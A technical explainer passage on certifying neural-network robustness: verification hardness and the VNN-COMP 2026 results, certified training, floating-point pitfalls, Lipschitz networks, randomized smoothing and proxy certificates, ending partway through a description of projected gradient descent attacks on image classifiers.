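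A verifier without branch and bound can therefore return "not verified" for a robust prediction. Showing that the prediction is fragile requires running the network on an actual input that changes it, such as (0.95, −0.05) at radius 1.05. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input with the best result from seven attacks, using small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The attacks overestimated the distance by only 2% to 5% on average. On networks of that size, a large gap between a certified radius and the best attack is therefore more likely to come from a loose bound than from weak attacks. Nobody can run the same comparison on networks too large for an exact method.

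### Why exact answers become expensive

Branch and bound may have to split every unstable unit, and each split can double the number of cases. Twenty unstable units give up to about a million cases, and 300 give up to about 10^90. Better bounds prune most of these cases in practice, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

There is a theoretical reason for this. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Marro and Lombardi proved that so is deciding whether an adversarial example exists in a norm ball. A problem is in NP if anyone can quickly check a "yes" answer given the right evidence, which here is the adversarial example itself. It is NP-complete if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete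 problems.

The proof turns 3SAT puzzles into networks. Solving a 3SAT puzzle means setting true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. If true is 1 and false is 0, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network can add up these outputs and change its prediction only when the total is 0. It also needs two units per variable to reject values between 0 and 1. An attacker who finds an input that changes the prediction has solved the puzzle, so finding adversarial examples must be at least as hard as solving 3SAT.

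Proving that no adversarial example exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. A single adversarial example is enough to disprove robustness, but a proof of robustness may have to rule out an enormous number of cases, and nobody knows how to make all such proofs short.

Verification remains hard even when a looser answer is acceptable. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would. In their survey, complete methods scale to CIFAR-10 networks, linear relaxations scale to Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes), and only randomized smoothing scales to full-size ImageNet.

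These are worst-case results, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. The number of unstable units matters more, and it depends on the radius and on how the network was trained. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units, which makes it harder to verify.

### The verification competition of 2026

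An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests how well verifiers work in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round, in which the organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limits for its instances, which are supposed to total no more than six hours.

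A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for giving up or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. Guessing therefore raises a tool's score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right.

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The networks ranged from synthetic test networks with as few as 100 parameters to VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million. They included fully connected and convolutional networks, vision transformers, and networks with weights restricted to +1 and −1. Many properties concerned ℓ∞ robustness, and others concerned power grids, aircraft collision warnings or malware detection.

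The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the bounds described above with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time per instance | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 186 |
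| ImageNet classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 177 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 160 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 |
| Challenging certified training | not listed | 6 min on average | 60 | 38 |

The 94% solve rate makes the state of the art look better than it is, because nearly a third of all instances came from the tiny sentence classifiers. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve, 199 were in six image-classification benchmarks. However, the proposers of the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer benchmarks had removed instances that basic CROWN could prove, so solve rates on those benchmarks are lower than they would be on random images.

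Typical verification problems can be much easier than the worst case, as the collision-warning networks show. Each network has 300 units. The original verification took from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the two-minute limit. The VGG16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the properties allow only one pixel to change.

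An entry called SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much splitting helps. It runs a gradient attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It produced 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Part of the difference comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple has no recorded results.

### Wrong verdicts

The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one result:

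| Tool | Penalised results in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how many proofs were unsound. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox samples inputs and reports a property as proved if the samples suggest that no violation exists, so it isn't a sound verifier, even though its results carry the same label as actual proofs.

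A tool with no penalties may still have given false proofs, because the correct answer is usually unknown and a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most instances with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

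Two benchmarks address this problem directly. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that gradient attacks have trouble finding. It exposed eight errors by NeuralSAT and one by α,β-CROWN, whose own team had proposed the benchmark. Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, had no penalties on either benchmark. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it solved 3,108 instances. A clean record on these two benchmarks is stronger evidence of soundness than one on other benchmarks, but together they include only 160 instances.

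α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 instances without a penalty, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The increase to 3,164 doesn't measure progress, because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. Both reports name independently checkable proofs as a long-term goal. If tools had to produce them, the organisers could check a claim of robustness as they already check a counterexample.

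### Training networks that are easier to certify

Networks trained in the ordinary way are hard to certify. Li and colleagues note that verifiers either take very long on them or return bounds too weak to be useful. Certified training deals with this by making the verifier's bound part of the training objective. With interval bounds, each training step does the following:

1. Propagate the intervals for the ball around a training image through the network.
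2. Take the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest possible score for every other class.
3. Compute the usual classification loss from these worst-case scores.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

The network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow, so the simple bound is much tighter than on an ordinary network. But the loss also penalises combinations of values that can't occur together, and training the network to avoid them lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

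Later methods therefore mix the interval loss with the loss on an adversarial example found by an attack. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses

loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss,

where α now sets the balance between the two. In the two-unit network at radius 0.6, the lowest margin an attack can find is 0.8 and the interval bound is −0.4. With the standard loss for two classes, log(1 + e^−margin), the attack loss is 0.37 and the interval loss is 0.91. An equal mixture gives 0.64. A small α lets the network concentrate on inputs that really exist, while the interval term still rewards it for being provable. (How certified training compares with adversarial training, which uses only the attack loss, depends on the attacks used to judge it.)

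Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues publish his results, which he describes as state of the art:

| ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
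| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The best certified accuracies are therefore about 66% at 2/255 and 35.5% at 8/255. The competition report doesn't compare them with those of other published networks, so another paper may report slightly higher ones.

Because α,β-CROWN is complete, only the inputs on which it times out remain undecided. Adding these to the certified accuracy gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy. At 2/255, this limit is 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. At 8/255, there are too few timeouts to make much difference.

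The mixture seems to have helped accuracy on unaltered images more than certified accuracy. At 8/255, Kaulen's standard network scores 0.2 points higher in certified accuracy than the interval-trained network in Lai and colleagues' comparison, and 8.3 points higher in accuracy on unaltered images. This is a rough comparison, since different researchers trained and verified the two networks.

Verification time now limits how useful such networks are. Across six networks, including two trained on Tiny ImageNet, verification timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images. The "challenging certified training" benchmark consists of 60 images from these runs, of which 18 had timed out and 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds.

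### When rounding breaks a proof

The calculations above assume that the network computes exactly with real numbers. In practice, networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. A proof about the exact network can therefore be false for the program that people run.

Suppose a network computes

margin = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.25

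for x between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic the large numbers cancel and the margin is x − 0.25, which is at least 0.25, so the prediction is provably robust. But above 16,777,216, 32-bit numbers are spaced two apart. The computer rounds x + 16,777,216 back to 16,777,216, and the margin comes out as −0.25 for every x in the range. The proof is mathematically correct, and the program still gives the wrong answer every time.

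The order of additions also affects the result. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Different processors add up long sums in different orders, so they can produce different scores from the same network and input. Trained networks rarely contain numbers this extreme, but smaller rounding errors can still change the verdict when the margin is close to zero.

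The 2025 competition ran into this problem. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on the machine that produced them but not on the machine that checked them. They therefore scored the tools twice, first requiring an exact violation and then accepting one that fell short by up to a millionth. The change turned some accepted proofs into wrong verdicts:

| Tool | Accepted proofs, exact check | Accepted proofs, small tolerance | Proofs lost |
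|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 18 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 19 |

51 proofs from these five verifiers depended on a difference of no more than a millionth. The proofs may still be correct because, as Ladner and colleagues point out, a property can hold exactly but fail once a small tolerance is allowed. But for those instances, a proof about exact numbers can't establish what the program does on every machine.

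The standard remedy is outward rounding. After each operation, the verifier rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the interval also contains any result the rounded calculation could produce. In the example above, x + 16,777,216 then lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The lower bound on the margin becomes −0.25, so the verifier correctly does not certify the prediction.

This protects the deployed program only if the verifier assumes the same precision and order of operations as the program uses. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when the tool runs on a CPU, and they mention GPUs separately as a way to handle larger networks. A user who needs the guarantee may therefore have to give up some speed. Lipschitz certificates, which bound how fast the scores can change, also need protection against rounding errors.

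Under the organisers' new rules for 2026, a counterexample's altered input must lie exactly inside the allowed set, and a fixed version of the software computes the output. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the organisers can't use that counterexample to declare another tool's proof wrong. Fixing the software version makes the scoring reproducible, although a borderline input could still get a different verdict on other software.

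## Computing a certified radius

The verifiers in the previous section give a yes-or-no result for a radius fixed in advance. Two other methods compute a radius for each input. One uses a network, such as BRONet, whose scores provably change slowly. The other, randomized smoothing, calculates the radius from the winning class's share of the vote. Both are mainly used for ℓ2 certificates.

### From margin to radius

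A function's Lipschitz constant L limits how far its output can move when its input moves. For a network F that computes a list of class scores,

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′.

The prediction changes only if another class catches up with the winner. If the list of scores can move a distance s, the fastest way to close the gap is to lower the winner by s/√2 and raise its rival by s/√2, which reduces the margin by √2 · s. An input change of size r moves the scores by at most Lr, so it reduces the margin by at most √2 · L · r. No smaller change than the following can alter the prediction:

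radius = margin / (L√2).

For the four-pixel classifier from the first section, L is √2 and the margin is 0.6. The formula gives 0.6 / (√2 · √2) = 0.3, the same ℓ2 radius as the direct calculation.

Once L is known, computing a certificate takes one run of the network. Without L, the margin does not show how robust the network is. Brau and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but that margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which gives a certified radius of 0.24.

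### Why the product of layer constants is loose

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. A ReLU unit never increases the distance between two values, so its constant is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on L for the whole network.

The bound assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together return the original input, so the true constant is 1 and the certified radius is 100 times too small. These errors multiply in a deep network, so overestimating by a factor of 1.5 at each of 20 layers makes the final bound more than 3,000 times too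 large.

### Orthogonal layers and margin losses

An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. If every layer's weight matrix is orthogonal, the layers cannot differ in which directions they stretch most, and the product of their Lipschitz constants is 1 at any depth.

The two-unit network from the previous section shows the benefit. Its first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so L is √2 and the margin falls by at most 2r. At the input (2, 1) the margin is 2, which gives a certified radius of 1. This is the largest radius possible, because the nearest input with a margin of zero is (2, 0), at a distance of 1.

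ReLU units still lose some of this precision because they turn all negative values into 0, which shrinks many distances. Many Lipschitz networks therefore instead use units such as those that sort pairs of values or take absolute values.

Ordinary gradient descent would quickly make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Early methods added a penalty to the training loss, which kept the weights only approximately orthogonal. Most later methods train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the weights from it with a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. A third approach changes the optimiser so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

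A small L is useless if the margins are small too. With L = 1, a certificate at radius ε requires a margin above √2 · ε, which is 0.2 at 36/255 and 0.6 at 108/255. Training can enforce this with the loss

max(0, √2 · L · ε − margin),

which is zero once the margin is large enough. The method in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), known as GloRo, adds an extra class instead. Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε, so it wins whenever the margin is too small for a certificate, and the usual classification loss then counts an error. In the four-pixel example, the scores are 1.5 and 0.9, and √2 · L is 2. At ε = 0.2 the extra class scores 1.3 and loses, so the image is certified. At ε = 0.4 it scores 1.7 and wins.

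These methods don't yet work well for transformers. Attention layers multiply parts of the input together, so their output can change arbitrarily fast and they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### LipNeXt and the older networks

Since Li and colleagues' survey, Lipschitz networks, like randomized smoothing, have scaled to full-size ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled a Lipschitz network called *LipNeXt* to two billion parameters. It has no attention layers or ordinary convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, shifts some channels by one position so that neighbouring parts of the image interact, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

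Hu and colleagues justify the shifts theoretically by proving that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to +1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

The optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by another that is very close to the identity. LipNeXt approximates this second matrix with a few terms of a series, which takes little computation but introduces small errors. Once per epoch, the training program removes these errors by replacing each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

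On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues report the following accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
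| LipNeXt, medium | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, large, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Among networks trained only on the original dataset, LipNeXt leads at the two smaller radii, but the older AOL and SLL still lead at 108/255. (Hu and colleagues mention only AOL as an exception, although SLL is also ahead in their figures.) However, AOL and SLL are about eight to ten points less accurate on unaltered images than the small LipNeXt. A ranking at 36/255 can therefore reverse at 108/255.

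At the larger radii, the medium LipNeXt did worse than the small one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and added images from a diffusion model to the training set to counter it. The generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 12 points, far more than any change of architecture in the table.

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii:

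| Network | Parameters | Unaltered (trained for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Unaltered (trained for 1) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

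The 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 come from different networks. Training for the larger radius lowered the two-billion-parameter version's accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points. At radius 36/255, it has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet with generated images, but its certified accuracy is only half a point higher. Its accuracy on unaltered images is almost five points higher. The improvement at radius 1 is more convincing, but LiResNet is the only Lipschitz network in that comparison.

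LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that whether L is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A certificate assumes that the matrices are exactly orthogonal, but rounding makes them only approximately orthogonal.

### An unsound certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that the program that computes GloRo's constants could certify fragile predictions. They trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's behaviour and true Lipschitz constants stayed essentially the same.

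The certifier now classed 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

The error was in power iteration, a routine that estimates a layer's spectral norm. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where M is the layer's weight matrix. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most, and the estimate is ‖Mv‖ / ‖v‖. To keep the numbers manageable, the program divides v by its length after each step. GloRo's code added 0.000000001 to the length first, to avoid dividing by zero. With very small weights, this constant exceeded the length, so the division left v too short and the estimate of L too low. The radius is the margin divided by L√2, so it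 came out too large.

Power iteration can be unsafe even without this bug. The spectral norm is the largest value of ‖Mv‖ / ‖v‖ over all directions, but power iteration measures the ratio in only one direction, so in exact arithmetic its estimate either equals the true value or falls below it. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. It repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, then takes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, and finally takes further square roots to undo the growth.

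For a layer that multiplies one input by 3 and the other by 2, the true constant is 3. If power iteration starts at (1, 1), the estimates are:

| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

If stopped immediately, power iteration would make the certified radius 18% too large, while Gram iteration would only make it smaller than necessary. If power iteration started at exactly (0, 1), it would return 2 no matter how long it ran.

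Tobler and colleagues found two more flaws. If several classes tied for the highest score, the code skipped the tied rivals, so it certified any radius for an input whose scores were all equal. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. Weights near 10⁻³⁸ also caused rounding errors that made the computed constants zero, so the code certified every prediction at every radius.

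They then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about the code. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. On networks trained normally with GloRo, its results were close to those of the original program:

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Original certifier | Verified certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.41% | 95.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.57% | 79.54% |
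| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.17% | 35.95% |

The flaws therefore probably had little effect on results from researchers who trained their own networks, especially since *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* reports running power iteration until it converged. The flaws matter when the network or the input comes from someone with a reason to cheat, such as a developer who advertises a robust model.

The verified program takes about eight milliseconds per prediction, but computing the constants for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours on a laptop. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its proof also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, so the rounding problem from the previous section remains in practice.

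### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one with no useful Lipschitz constant. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard algorithm in 2019:

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, make a small number of noisy copies this way, and run the base classifier on them. The most common answer becomes the candidate class.
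2. Make a much larger number of new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that the base classifier chooses the candidate on a noisy copy. The bound may be wrong with a small probability, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. The second step needs new copies because the winning class may have won the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would overstate its probability.

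The formula comes from the case where the base classifier separates the candidate class from all others by a flat boundary at distance d from the input. Noise carries a copy across the boundary only if its component toward the boundary exceeds d, so the candidate's probability is p = Φ(d/σ). An attacker who moves the input to the boundary makes the vote a tie, and this takes a change of size d = σΦ⁻¹(p). A flat boundary is the worst case, since for any other base classifier with the same p, the attacker has to move the input at least as far.

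The certificate covers only the majority vote, so someone who certifies the vote but deploys the base classifier alone to save time has no certified guarantee.

### Smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate

Smoothing also limits how fast a score can change with the input. If p(x) is the probability that the base classifier chooses a given class on noisy copies of x, the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Brau and colleagues point out that this bound holds however erratic the base classifier is.

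The gap between two transformed scores can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. Dividing the gap by this rate gives

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes. If nothing is known about the runner-up, the safe assumption is p_B = 1 − p_A, which gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A) again. Knowing more about it can help. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.45, compared with 0.26 from p_A alone.

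Lipschitz networks and smoothing both compute the certified radius by dividing a margin by a rate of change. In a Lipschitz network, layers with a small L are difficult to build, but computing the margin then takes one run. With smoothing, σ sets the rate of change, but estimating the margin takes many runs.

### How many votes a radius needs

Even a unanimous vote can't prove that p equals 1. If all n copies vote for the same class, the lower bound at a failure probability of 0.001 is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.001. This puts a ceiling on the radius:

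| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Multiplying the number of votes by ten, from 100,000 to a million, adds only 0.26 to the largest possible radius.

Hu and colleagues consider smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, because some certificates may be false. They also say that more confidence requires many more noisy copies. But with 100,000 votes, cutting the failure probability from 0.001 to one in a million only lowers the largest certifiable radius from 1.91 to 1.82. If 90,000 of the votes agree, the radius is about 0.63 at either confidence level.

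The number of runs is a more serious problem. Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set with 100,000 votes each takes five billion runs of the model. According to Hu and colleagues, most evaluations therefore use at most 1,000 images. With 1,000 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

### Choosing the noise level

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify. The table shows the probability p that the winning class needs at each noise level:

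| σ | Needed for radius 0.5 | Needed for radius 1 | Largest radius with 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97.7% | 99.997% (out of reach) | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 1.91 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 3.81 |

For pixel values between 0 and 1, even σ = 0.5 is heavy noise. On an ImageNet photograph, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 194, roughly a hundred times the largest radius certifiable at that σ. An ordinary classifier does badly on such images, so researchers usually train the base classifier on noisy copies of the training images.

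In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues popularised an alternative that puts a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, in front of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. The certificate remains valid because the diffusion model and the classifier together form the base classifier for smoothing, and the proof holds for any base classifier.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested both approaches on 2,048 ImageNet images with σ = 0.5. The first is a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, and the second combines a diffusion denoiser with a large vision transformer.

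| ℓ2 radius | ResNet-50, 2,000 copies | Denoiser and transformer, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | 48.2% |

The denoiser makes almost no difference at radius 0 but adds seven points at 0.75. Some of that gain may come from the larger number of copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues used these systems as baselines for a method that needs less computation, so the figures don't show the best that smoothing can achieve.

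Even so, smoothing does better than Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.14 (about 36/255), the smoothed ResNet-50 has 56.1% certified accuracy, while the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 41.2%. But smoothing requires 2,000 runs per image instead of one, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ balls

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes, dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d, as before, gives an ℓ∞ radius of 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 1.3/255 on ImageNet. Certifying 8/255 on ImageNet would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, even if the vote were unanimous.

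A better conversion can't fix this for Gaussian noise. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and can face any direction, including the one in which every pixel changes by the same amount. Changing all d values in the image by ε then moves the input ε√d straight towards the boundary. Any certificate that uses only p and σ must allow for this case, so its ℓ∞ radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(p) / √d. A particular network may be more robust than that, but proving it would require more information than p and σ.

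### Cheaper proxy certificates

Most inputs to a deployed system are not attacks, so running the model 2,000 times on each one is wasteful. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose replacing most of those runs with a quick proxy test whose error rate they control statistically. Their method, ProxC, runs the model on one noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the predicted class's score exceeds a threshold.

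The threshold is set by running the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images, then choosing the lowest value at which the proxy approves acceptably few of the images rejected by the certificate. This count is cautious because some rejected images are actually robust.

The guarantee limits false approvals, where an attacker has changed the prediction and the proxy approves it anyway. With the limit set to 5%, at most 5% of future inputs should on average be false approvals, even if the attacker alters every one of them within the radius. To allow for those alterations, the calibration has to meet a stricter limit of

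Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at radius 0.14 but only 0.4% at radius 0.5. The proxy therefore becomes much more conservative as the radius grows, as the results for ResNet-50 show:

| ℓ2 radius | Approved by full certificate | Approved by proxy | Certified accuracy, full | Certified accuracy, proxy | False approvals by proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
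| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |

There is no proxy result at radius 0.75. Meeting the stricter limit there, 0.08%, would take about 1,200 calibration images even if the proxy made no mistakes on them. A variant that draws up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image avoids much of this penalty. With the vision transformer, it approves 38.9% of images at 0.75, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate.

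Approving an input takes one run instead of 1,950, but choosing the class still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies. The total is 51 runs instead of 2,000, about 39 times fewer. A more cautious option is to run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. At radius 0.14, this takes 829 runs per image on average, 2.4 times fewer than smoothing alone.

In exchange, the user gives up the guarantee for individual inputs. Smoothing's failure probability of 0.001 applies to every input separately, including one an attacker picked, because the only randomness is in the noise. The proxy's 5% is an average over inputs, noise and calibration sets, so the rate can be higher for some classes or for a particular calibration set. The measured rate was 5.8% for the vision transformer at radius 0.

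The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. At radius 0.5 the proxy approves 29% of inputs, so the guarantee would still hold if about one in six approvals were false. The measured share of false approvals was much lower, about one in a hundred.

An average gives little protection against an attacker who can choose the starting image. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the original images come from the same distribution as the calibration set and that the attacker can't influence which ones arrive. An attacker can also benefit from repeated attempts, because each submission gets new noise. If the proxy wrongly approves a particular altered image 20% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one approval. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where a known error rate is tolerable, for example to audit large datasets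 or to decide which inputs need the full certificate.

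## Searching a norm ball for failures

Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. A white-box attack can use the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the scores, while a black-box attack has access only to the model's outputs.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It tries to increase the loss, the same measure of error that training tries to reduce. For two classes the loss is log(1 + e^−margin), so increasing it lowers the margin. Inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the attack works like this:

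1. Pick a random starting point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.
4. Project the result back into the ball by clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1.
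5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, stopping early if the prediction changes.
6. If the prediction never changed, restart from another random point.

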